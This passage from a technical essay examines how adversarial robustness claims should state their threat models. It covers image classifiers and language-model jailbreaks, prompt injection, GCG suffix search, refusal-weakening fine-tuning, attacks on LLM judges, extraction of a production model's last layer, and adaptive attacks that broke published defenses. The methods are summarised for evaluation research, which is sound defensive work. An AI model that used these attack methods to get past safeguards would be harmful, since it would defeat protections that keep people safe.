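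Without ε, evaluators also lose a useful check. If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, something is wrong with the test. But a language model could in principle refuse a harmful request however the user words it, and Schwinn and colleagues note that even unlimited attacks broke models only with considerable manual effort. So when an attack on a language model fails, the evaluator can't use this check to tell whether the model is robust or the search was weak.

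The older framework still fits models that accept images. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran projected gradient descent on the image input of two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how accurately they answered questions about the pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, especially with larger perturbations. Most text attacks lack the norm, perturbation budget and fairly objective measure of success that this experiment has.

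Early evaluations checked whether a jailbreak had worked by searching the answer for set phrases or using human raters, while later ones mostly use another language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing. Newer judges may well be better, but even a small error rate matters when the attacker has many tries. For example, if a judge flags 2% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still show at least one false success on about a third of requests after 20 tries, and on almost two thirds after 50.

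When a judge decides whether an attack succeeded, the attack's result is not automatically an upper bound on robustness, because someone still has to confirm the judge's verdict. The attacker may also influence the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports attacks on judge models, made without access to their weights, that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable one. Prompt injection often allows a more objective test, since an evaluator can check whether an agent sent an email or deleted a file.

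### Attempts as a budget

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and work the next time. An attacker can also reword it. Evaluators therefore report success after a number of attempts, which acts as a budget much as the number of queries does for image attacks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

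1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Published success rates grow more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an Anthropic model's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The table compares these figures with two simple calculations.

| Attempts | Reported success | Same 4.7% chance in every case | No chance in 37% of cases, 7.5% in the rest |
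|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column fits closely, although other mixtures of easy and hard cases could too. Readers can't determine from the single-attempt figure alone whether repeated attempts will eventually break every case or only some. A developer who limits users to one attempt needs a different row of the table from one who allows 100, even though both face black-box attackers.

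The type of agent can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the developer's description of its tests) for Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

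The number of attempts on the target doesn't include the work of preparing the attack. An attacker may search for hours on a private model and then send the target one message. An evaluation should count both the preparation and the messages sent to the target, as it would count both surrogate training and final queries for an image attack. It should also say whether the attacker repeats a fixed prompt or revises it after each failure, because sending the same prompt 100 times is a different test from revising it 100 times.

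### The model and the system around it

Users of a commercial service rarely interact with just the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes three layers of safeguards: the model's refusals, classifiers that detect misuse, and offline detection afterwards. An agent adds tools and permissions, and a developer may give the model instructions in a system prompt. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's website than through the bare API.

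An attacker may therefore have white-box access to the model without knowing anything about the filters. Suppose a company hosts an open-weight model behind a private classifier. An attacker can download the model, compute its gradients and find prompts that overcome its refusals, but this search doesn't account for the classifier. The attacker has full knowledge of the model but only partial knowledge of the system, so "white-box attack" would overstate their access to the service. The filter can matter a great deal. Maloyan reports that a multi-layer defense cut attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%.

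A company may report how well its hosted service resists jailbreaks, but if the weights are public, that result doesn't apply to someone who downloads them and runs the model without the service's classifier. Even when the weights are secret, one model may come in several versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same model with two levels of safeguards, so evaluators who report a jailbreak rate have to state which version they tested.

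The safeguards may also depend on the attacker's account. OpenAI treats accounts more conservatively if it assesses them as higher risk. Repeated attacks from one account could therefore face stricter safeguards than the first attempt, and an evaluator's account may face different ones from an attacker's.

### Four kinds of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access to a language model. The first gives the attacker the weights, internal states and gradients. The second gives the scores or probabilities for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The third gives only the generated text. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, create a fourth kind of access.

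| What the attacker has | Closest term for image attacks | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Gradient-based | Compute gradients, retrain the model, and test privately without limit |
| Token probabilities | Score-based | Measure whether a change makes a chosen answer more likely |
| Text only | Hard-label, but only loosely | Read each answer and judge how close it came |
| Fine-tuning interface | None | Change the model's weights without seeing them |

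The comparison with hard-label attacks is loose because an attacker who sees only a language model's text answers still gets far more information than an image attacker who sees only a label such as "cat" or "dog". One refusal may give no reason, while another explains its reason or provides half of what the user wanted. The attacker can have a second model grade these answers and use the grades in place of the score that the target model does not return.

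Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-based attack on text, shows why an algorithm's name doesn't settle whether an attack is white-box or black-box. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin complying with a request. Tokens can only be swapped, not changed slightly as pixels can, and a gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. GCG therefore uses gradients only to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which works best.

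The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack takes a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues give its usual settings as 500 steps with 512 model evaluations each, or 256,000 evaluations to optimize a suffix of only 20 tokens. By comparison, each run of a gradient attack in AutoAttack takes 100 iterations.

A paper that reports "a GCG attack" could mean any of three experiments:

- The evaluator runs GCG on the target itself, which requires the target's weights. This is a white-box attack if the target has no other defense, or if the attacker knows the defense too.
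- The evaluator runs GCG on an open model and sends the result to a closed one. This is a transfer attack, with white-box access to the surrogate and black-box access to the target.
- The evaluator replays strings that someone else published earlier. The target may be open or closed, but the test uses no gradients from any model and doesn't adapt to the defense.

Only the first experiment measures how well the model resists a gradient search run against it, and that measurement may still be poor. Schwinn and colleagues point out that white-box attacks reliably broke undefended image classifiers, while automated attacks on language models often have success rates well below 100%, even against undefended models. An attacker with the weights can also run text attacks on their own copy of the model, and these may work better than a gradient attack.

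Fine-tuning access isn't white-box, because the customer can't see the weights, but it also gives the customer a power that an ordinary black-box attacker lacks, which is to change them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a handful of training examples could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a closed OpenAI model. A claim that a model resists altered inputs doesn't cover an attacker who alters the model itself. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the threat model needs to include or exclude it explicitly, along with any checks on the training data and the finished model.

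### Systems that are partly public

A company may train an open-weight model further and keep the new weights secret. Attackers can still study the base model. How much this helps them depends on how far the additional training changed the model's behavior, which outsiders may not know. Maloyan's attacks on judges transferred between open models up to 62.6% of the time, so a surrogate can be useful even when it isn't the target's base model. The base model will often be a better surrogate, though retraining against a particular attack could remove some of that advantage. "Black-box, with the base model's weights public" describes this attacker more accurately than "white-box" or "black-box" alone.

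An open model trained on a closed model's answers may be a good surrogate for attacking the closed model, even if the closed model's weights stay secret. Zou and colleagues computed some of their attacks on Vicuna, an open model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. The attacks transferred especially well to OpenAI's models, and the researchers suggested that this training might be the reason.

A second mixed case arises in systems that use an image encoder to convert a picture into a list of numbers, which they pass to a language model. If the encoder is public, an attacker can compute exact gradients from the pixels to those numbers, but not through the rest of the system. The attacker therefore has white-box access to the encoder and black-box access to everything after it. This resembles the earlier test of image purifiers, in which the attacker had the exact classifier and lacked only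 the purifier. If the company retrains its copy of the encoder, even the attack on the encoder becomes a transfer attack.

Access can also grow during an attack. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of several closed models through ordinary commercial interfaces. They used a fact about the last layer. A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector *h* with *d* entries, then multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

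*z* = *W h*

Every possible score vector *z* is a combination of the *d* columns of *W*, and *d* may be only a few thousand even when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. In a toy model with five tokens and *d* = 2, each answer has five scores, but any two independent score vectors can be combined to produce all the others. Someone who collects enough score vectors will find that new ones stop adding independent directions, and the number of independent directions is *d*. They can also use these vectors to recover *W* up to an unknown change of coordinates.

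The attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and confirmed that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimated that extracting that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

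This attack is still black-box, because it starts with score access and gets everything else through queries. It doesn't give the attacker gradients with respect to the input, which would require all the layers below. But it shows that how much information "access to scores" reveals depends on details such as how many token probabilities the interface returns and whether users can adjust them.

### The case for simpler objectives

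Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on language models could repeat the worst habits of image research, with less chance of correcting them. They classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box, gray-box, black-box or no-box. They prefer white-box tests because these allow the strongest attacks and give a defense no credit for keeping its details secret. Image researchers could adopt this standard because they published their models. Many studies of language models instead target proprietary systems, and even studies of open-weight models often lack details of the training data and safety measures.

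A closed system makes improvements hard to interpret. After Zou and colleagues showed that GCG strings worked on proprietary models, some developers updated their systems and the strings stopped working. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or a filter was blocking the strings. The service may also change before anyone can repeat the test.

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems whose outcomes are easy to check. One is whether a model will use slurs, which software can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when the input contains a particular trigger. The evaluator then knows that a successful input exists, so a search that finds nothing has failed. This restores the check that was lost with ε. They also ask for open models, shared leaderboards and research interfaces that keep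 a model version fixed for a guaranteed period.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tasks have limits, so they present them as a complement to realistic tests. Real attackers face filters, monitoring and tools as well as a model, and people have found simple jailbreaks by hand that automated benchmarks missed. Progress on an artificial task might create false confidence, and fast-improving models could make a narrow benchmark obsolete. Using simple tasks alongside realistic tests seems right, because a hidden-key test can show which search algorithm is better but can't support a claim that a commercial agent is safe from prompt injection.

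They expected that outsiders, who had broken large numbers of published defenses for image models, would be unlikely to do the same for language models because the attacks take too much time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues did it later the same year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so smaller groups may still lack the resources.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attackers

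Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defenses ranged from carefully worded instructions to additional training on known attacks. Their designers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or ready-made algorithms given little compute, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

The new attackers knew each defense and adjusted to it. Nasr and colleagues used gradient search, reinforcement learning, human attackers, and evolutionary search guided by a language model. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring system.

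Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two instruction-based defenses let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the attacks from the adaptive search. A third, which uses an optimized instruction to prevent jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time under reinforcement learning and 96% under gradient search. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by these results because they tested different defenses on different benchmarks.

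The results reverse the usual practice in image research, where evaluators start with gradient attacks and add a query-based attack to catch mistakes. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend the three methods that work directly with text. A black-box algorithm may therefore provide the strongest evidence about robustness against a white-box attacker. Evaluators who equate white-box evaluation with running GCG will tend to overestimate robustness.

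The study also gave attackers plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense which fails after 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs doesn't have the kind of security that cryptography provides. Such a failure is a good reason to reject a general claim of robustness, but it doesn't show how often the defense would fail under a different threat model, such as one in which a service blocks each attacker after ten tries.

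### What recent system cards specify

Developers' tests now distinguish several kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately evaluates static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, which unfold over several messages, and prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on two later models, also separates multi-turn jailbreaks from prompt injection. The journalist 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that these two models resisted adaptive multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI tried. In tests of indirect prompt injection, they scored 97.13% and 95.80%. OpenAI links these scores to its automated red-teaming method, GPT-Red, which it also used to train the models. If GPT-Red generated the test attacks too, the scores may be less informative about attackers who use other methods.

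OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the service's failure rate could be lower or higher than 8.5%, because classifiers might stop some of the requests the model didn't refuse, and a persistent attacker might eventually get past some of the refusals.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent would meet, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures look far better than those for Opus 4.5, but the tests may have used different attacks.

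Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported prompt-injection evaluation, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modeling for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a separate part on biological and chemical threats. SecureBio, an outside organization that assesses biological risks, describes tests with the safeguards on, partly off and fully off in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

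The table shows what these headline results specify. A dash means the result doesn't specify that item, though the full card may. The last column lists what a reader should look up before comparing the figures.

| Result | Attack | Attempts | Safeguards | What to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | Strong prompt injections | 1, 10 and 100 | On, but not separated by layer | Whether the attacker adapts between attempts |
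| Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | Prompt injection, by type of agent | Up to 200 | On and off | What the attacker knows about the safeguards |
| Opus 5 (The Decoder) | Prompt injection of browser agents | – | – | Attempts per scenario, and which safeguards were on |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Prompt injection and malicious use of agents | – | Production additions off in agent tests | Attempts, adaptivity and which tests this covers |
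| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber jailbreaks | – | Model refusals measured | Whether the prompts were fixed or adaptive |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (鲍) | Adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks | Several budgets | – | The size of each budget |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (SecureBio) | Requests for help with evading screening | – | On, partly off and fully off | Whether rewording the requests changes the result |

None of these results comes with a simple white-box or black-box label, and adding one would help little. The developers have the weights, but the attackers they simulate mostly send text. Two text-only attackers can still differ greatly if one gets a single attempt and the other gets 200, or if only one faces a classifier.

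### The auditor's access and the attacker's

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need to do more than send prompts and read answers. With the weights and gradients, an auditor can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to look for abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. Black-box access makes it difficult to test the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, documentation and internal test results, which can show auditors where to look.

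The most practical objection to giving auditors white-box access is that shared weights could leak. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises, under legal agreements, or through an interface that lets them run white-box tools without receiving the weights. These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and they give the developer some control over the audit.

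Nasr and colleagues' results weaken another part of the case. If text-based attacks beat gradient attacks, an auditor looking for jailbreaks may gain less from gradients than Casper and colleagues expected. That doesn't affect the arguments for fine-tuning, internal inspection or documentation, or the need to test components separately. GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of that need.

SecureBio tested versions of that model with the same weights but different safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had turned off the system's biological classifiers but left the model's own safeguards in place. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them all from the start, so an auditor who could use only the public service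 would have seen no problem. To find it, SecureBio needed access to a version with one layer turned off, but it did not need gradients.

Each version also corresponded to a different attacker. The production version showed what SecureBio's requests would achieve against the public service. The version without classifiers showed what someone could do after getting past that layer, and the version with no safeguards showed what the model could do if both layers failed. An attacker who steals the weights could remove the classifiers immediately and might train away the refusals, so the last version is the most relevant to theft.

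An auditor's access shouldn't determine the label for the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on a model's internal activations may seem unrealistic because they require white-box access, and that they are mostly useful to developers. An auditor can use the same attacks to expose weaknesses before an outsider finds a way to reach them through text. But producing a harmful answer by manipulating activations doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with a prompt. The reverse error is more dangerous. If an auditor who can only send prompts finds nothing, that offers little reassurance about an attacker who has stolen the weights.

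## How to state the threat model behind a robustness claim

Listing an attacker's access, as in "black-box, with up to 1,000 score queries and no surrogate", clears up most of the confusion about labels. To check a robustness claim, readers also need to know what the attacker may change, how the evaluator searched for errors, and which images the evaluator used. Researchers call this kind of description a threat model, though many use the term for only one part of it.

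### Two meanings of "threat model"

For Carlini and colleagues, a threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Many papers on image classifiers use the term only for the set of changes the attacker may make. In the AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein define it as the "feasible set of the attack":

{ *z* ∈ *D* : *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ ε }

Here *x* is the original image, *D* is the set of valid images, and *d* measures the distance between two images. The formula is the same whether the attacker has the weights or sees only labels.

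In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues also define the threat model by the set of allowed perturbations, just after stating that the attacker knows the whole model. Users of their code select the threat model with the option `threat_model='Linf'`, which specifies only the norm. The example command omits ε, which the leaderboard fixes for each dataset. RobustBench also has a "threat model" for common corruptions, which imitate natural changes to an image, though Croce and colleagues note that this setting has no attacker.

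A threat model that gives only the norm and budget omits the attacker's access to the model. PubDef, a defense against transfer attacks, has 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the best transfer attack, but 0% when an attacker with the same norm and budget has its weights. Either number could appear in a table headed "ℓ∞ threat model".

Using "threat model" to mean only the allowed changes to an input does little harm on a leaderboard whose rules fix everything else. But when someone quotes a score elsewhere, readers may assume that the term also covers the attacker's knowledge. "Perturbation set" is a clearer name for the allowed changes.

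### Three statements about access

An evaluator should state separately which attacker the claim covers, what access the evaluator had, and what access each attack used. Most papers describe only the attacker or neither party. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes both, under the heading "Threat Model and Evaluator Knowledge".

Wang and colleagues' method, structural gradient alignment, computes one gradient per image, without running an attack, and measures how well the areas where the model is most sensitive line up with the image's edges. They expect robust models to be sensitive mainly to such stable structure. They specify that the evaluator can query the model and compute input gradients, but doesn't modify the model or create adversarial examples. The evaluator needs a few unlabeled public images, but no labeled test set or information about the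 training. They also list the information used to choose the settings for each version of the method. For the calibrated version, for instance, this includes the known robustness ranking of some other models.

On public images, the uncalibrated version agreed with rankings from projected gradient descent or AutoAttack on 83.72% of model pairs. The evaluator has gradients but does not search for errors, so the result is not a white-box score or a robust accuracy against any attacker. Wang and colleagues offer it as a quick screening before tests with real attacks.

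An evaluator may also have more power than the attacker. In the audit by Jung and Szyller, the auditor relabels some training images, which the attacker can't do. A reader who confused the auditor with the attacker would think the attack required tampering with the training set.

| Evaluation | Attacker the claim covers | Evaluator's access | Access the attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own classifier with a label-only attack | Outsiders who can upload pictures | Weights | Labels |
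| Jung and Szyller's audit | Someone with the weights who can't alter the training | Weights and training data, with permission to alter the data | Gradients |
| Wang and colleagues' alignment score | None directly | Outputs, input gradients and a few public images | No attack |

If the attacker in the claim could run every attack in the test, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against that attacker. The bound may be loose if the attacks used far fewer resources than the attacker has. If the attacks used something the attacker lacks, the result isn't a bound for that attacker. For example, a company that uses gradients to cut its classifier's accuracy to 40% hasn't shown that an outsider with 100 label queries could do the same.

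### A template for the claim

The template below lists these points as fields. An evaluator should fill in the fields for knowledge, feedback, queries and surrogates once for the attacker and again for each attack, because the answers may differ.

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Security against a real attacker, worst-case testing, or comparison of models |
| Goal | Any error or a specific one, and what counts as success |
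| Allowed changes | The norm and ε, with a reason for both |
| Knowledge | Weights, training data, defense and random numbers, each separately |
| Feedback | Labels, top scores, all scores or gradients |
| Queries | The number per image, and the number spent beforehand on training a surrogate |
| Surrogates | Which models, and how their data, architecture and training compare with the target's |
| Compute | Forward and backward passes per image, restarts, running time and hardware |
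| Adaptivity | Which attacks someone designed for this defense, if any |
| Versions | The exact model, the attack library and its release, and any changed settings |
| Test inputs | The dataset, the number of images, how the evaluator chose them, and accuracy without an attack |

The purpose of the evaluation comes first because it affects the other answers. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to test robustness: to stop a real attacker, to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to measure progress toward human-level abilities. Someone protecting a spam filter whose weights are secret needs a different test from someone studying the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. If the purpose is security, Carlini and colleagues ask that the threat model describe a realistic attacker.

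If a system can refuse to classify an image, the evaluator has to say whether a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects results on ordinary images, because a system that rejects everything would never make an error.

#### The perturbation budget

Croce and colleagues take RobustBench's budgets from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. That is a good reason not to make ε too large, but it doesn't explain why ε should be 8/255 rather than 6/255, and the choice can change which model looks best. In this example, the second column gives the smallest perturbation that fools each model on each of five images, in units of 1/255.

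| Model | Smallest successful perturbations | Accuracy at ε = 4 | At ε = 8 | At ε = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 9, 9, 10 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 6, 7, 7, 12, 14 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Model A wins at 8/255 but loses at the other two budgets. Rankings of real models also change with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied ε around the RobustBench values. On CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

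Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy as a curve over all budgets, and they rank models by how far each curve falls below the best accuracy any model reaches at each budget. This avoids picking an ε. But the ranking also counts accuracy at budgets a particular attacker may never have, so a claim about that attacker still needs a specific ε, preferably with the curve next to it. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the curve, partly as a check on the attack. The curve should extend until the attack succeeds on every image, and a larger budget should always raise the success rate.

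#### Knowledge, randomness and adaptivity

Stating the attacker's access to the weights, training data and defense separately avoids disputes over what "white-box" and "gray-box" mean. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one security paper whose white-box attacker has the training data and another whose white-box attacker explicitly doesn't. For black-box attackers, answering the four questions that Suya and colleagues ask about queries, feedback and data provides most of the wording of the threat model.

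The threat model for a randomized defense also needs to include what the attacker knows about the random numbers. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing these numbers to a single value and checking that the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it, and averaging over more draws won't help.

Under adaptivity, "none" is an acceptable answer as long as the paper states it. If someone designed an attack for the defense, the evaluator should state which loss the attack used and whether it had access to the whole defense, from input to output. Readers can then check for the mistakes that Tramèr and colleagues found in other papers' adaptive attacks.

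#### Test inputs

Small samples limit how precise a claim can be. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, for example, runs AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images per model. An accuracy near 50% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of one point between two models could easily be due to chance.

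Evaluators should also say whether anyone tuned the defense on the images used to test it. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is using test data to choose settings.

### Why compute and software versions matter

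Two evaluators can run attacks with the same name and get very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. The comparison was needed because papers proposing new attacks had tested them on different models with different measures of success, used rewritten versions of older attacks, and allowed unequal amounts of computation.

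AttackBench runs each attack on the same models with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds for each image. An attack's "optimality" measures how close its curve of accuracy against ε comes to the curve built from the best result of any attack on each image. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the benchmark found a smaller perturbation on any image.

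APGD, the algorithm behind two of AutoAttack's four attacks, also has a version for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version made five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbations. It would probably have done better with more passes.

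An attack's original code isn't always the best choice. On ImageNet, with the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in the original code. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. If a paper reports only "APGD", readers can't tell which version it used, so it should name the library, the loss and the number of restarts.

Cinà and colleagues found that one attack's original code crashed unless every starting image already fooled the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later paper by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises practitioners to check an attack's code before relying on it, since a model that withstands a poor implementation may be easy to fool with a better one.

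Iteration counts are an unreliable way to compare computation. An ordinary gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass, but some versions of FAB need two backward passes because they compute the gradients of two logits separately. Croce and Hein add that an attack with a badly chosen step size may stop improving after a few iterations, so a high iteration count doesn't prove the search was thorough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same.

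Researchers also use "query" in two senses. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass as a query, so their "4,000 queries" measures computation by someone who has the weights. For Square Attack, 4,000 queries would mean 4,000 images sent to the target. Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into sets with fixed limits on passes and compared these with AutoAttack on 13 models. The limit affected the results for the ℓ1 norm, where their set matched or beat AutoAttack on eight models with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

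Reporting the running time also helps readers judge whether they can repeat a test. Wang and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one high-end GPU to evaluate a large ImageNet model on 1,000 images.

Papers on adversarial machine learning often leave out costs and code. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, none counted the cost of human work, and only half released their code.

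A robustness claim takes longer to check when the code is missing. Carlini and colleagues report that, for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, rebuilding defenses took five times as long as evaluating their security. They ask designers to release the exact model they tested and a one-line command that runs the complete defense on an image.

### Why a completed checklist is not enough

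Many of the template's fields come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, whose first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time did not. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in some earlier evaluation, so the checklist may not catch a new defense that fails in a new way.

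Croce and Hein built AutoAttack partly because even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines sometimes evaluated their defenses badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* presents AutoAttack as a response to the checklist, citing its fixed settings and variety of attacks. AutoAttack covers several checklist items, including the gradient-free attack, but it has no hard-label or transfer attack. No fixed suite can meet the checklist's requirement for attacks designed for the specific defense.

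The template has the same weakness, since a paper can fill in every field truthfully and still report a poor search. But the fields let a reader see that the search was poor, for example because the only attack ran for ten steps.

### Three vague claims rewritten

The claim "Our model is robust to black-box and white-box attacks, including AutoAttack" gives no accuracy, norm, budget or goal. "Including" suggests that there were other attacks, but the claim doesn't name them. The black-box test may have been the Square Attack inside AutoAttack, so a single run of the suite could be the basis for the whole claim.

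With Croce and Hein's results for the Carmon model, a checkable version would be:

> The model's CIFAR-10 accuracy is 89.69% without an attack. We estimate that an attacker who knows the complete model and may change each input value by up to 8/255 to cause any error can reduce this accuracy to about 59.5%. We had the weights and ran standard AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. Square Attack alone, with up to 5,000 score queries per image, reduced accuracy to 66.63%. We did not design an attack specifically for this model.

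This version separates the estimate, which concerns an attacker, from the evidence for it. Anyone can refute the estimate by finding a better attack within the same limits. The last sentence is a warning that nobody has yet looked for weaknesses specific to the model.

Now suppose that a paper says "Our model is robust to black-box attacks" after running only Square. One of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models, tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, supports this narrower claim:

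> We assume the attacker is an outsider who sees all ten scores, may send 5,000 queries per image and has no surrogate model. The attacker can change each input value by up to 0.02 and succeeds by causing any error. We estimate that this attacker can reduce accuracy from 93.44% to about 88.6%. We ran only Square Attack and did not test attackers who have gradients, surrogates or more queries.

The full suite reduced this model's accuracy to 0%. The narrow claim is consistent with that result because it covers only attackers without gradients, and it correctly gives readers no reason to trust the model if its weights leak. The original wording also covered outside attackers with surrogate models, a case the paper never tested.

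A paper that tested only transfer might claim that its model "resists transferred adversarial examples". For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed with transfer attacks, the evidence would support this:

> We estimate that an attacker who has only the four surrogate models below, and who submits one altered image without first querying the target model, causes an error on about 7% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. We ran projected gradient descent on each surrogate. The error rate was 0.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 6.8% to 7.4% with the three robust networks. We used 500 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly without an attack.

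The estimate uses the robust surrogates because an attacker who holds all four would choose one of the better ones.

| Claim | What would refute it | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoAttack | Any attack within 8/255 that leaves clearly less than 59.5% on the same images | Larger changes, other norms, altered training data |
| Square only | A score-based attack with at most 5,000 queries that does clearly more damage | Gradients, surrogates, more queries |
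| Transfer only | A better algorithm on the same four surrogates | Other surrogates, queries to the target |

The last column applies Carlini and colleagues' rule that an attack breaks a claim only if it stays within the stated threat model. Attacks outside it can still be important. If an attacker with a fifth surrogate fools the ResNet-50 on 30% of images, its owner should worry, even though the claim about four surrogates remains true.

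The rule protects only designers who state their limits in advance. Someone who wrote "robust to black-box attacks" can't object afterwards that an attacker used a surrogate model. Narrowing the threat model also isn't enough to make a claim worthwhile, since a security defense needs to address an attacker who might plausibly exist.

### Whether white-box should be the default

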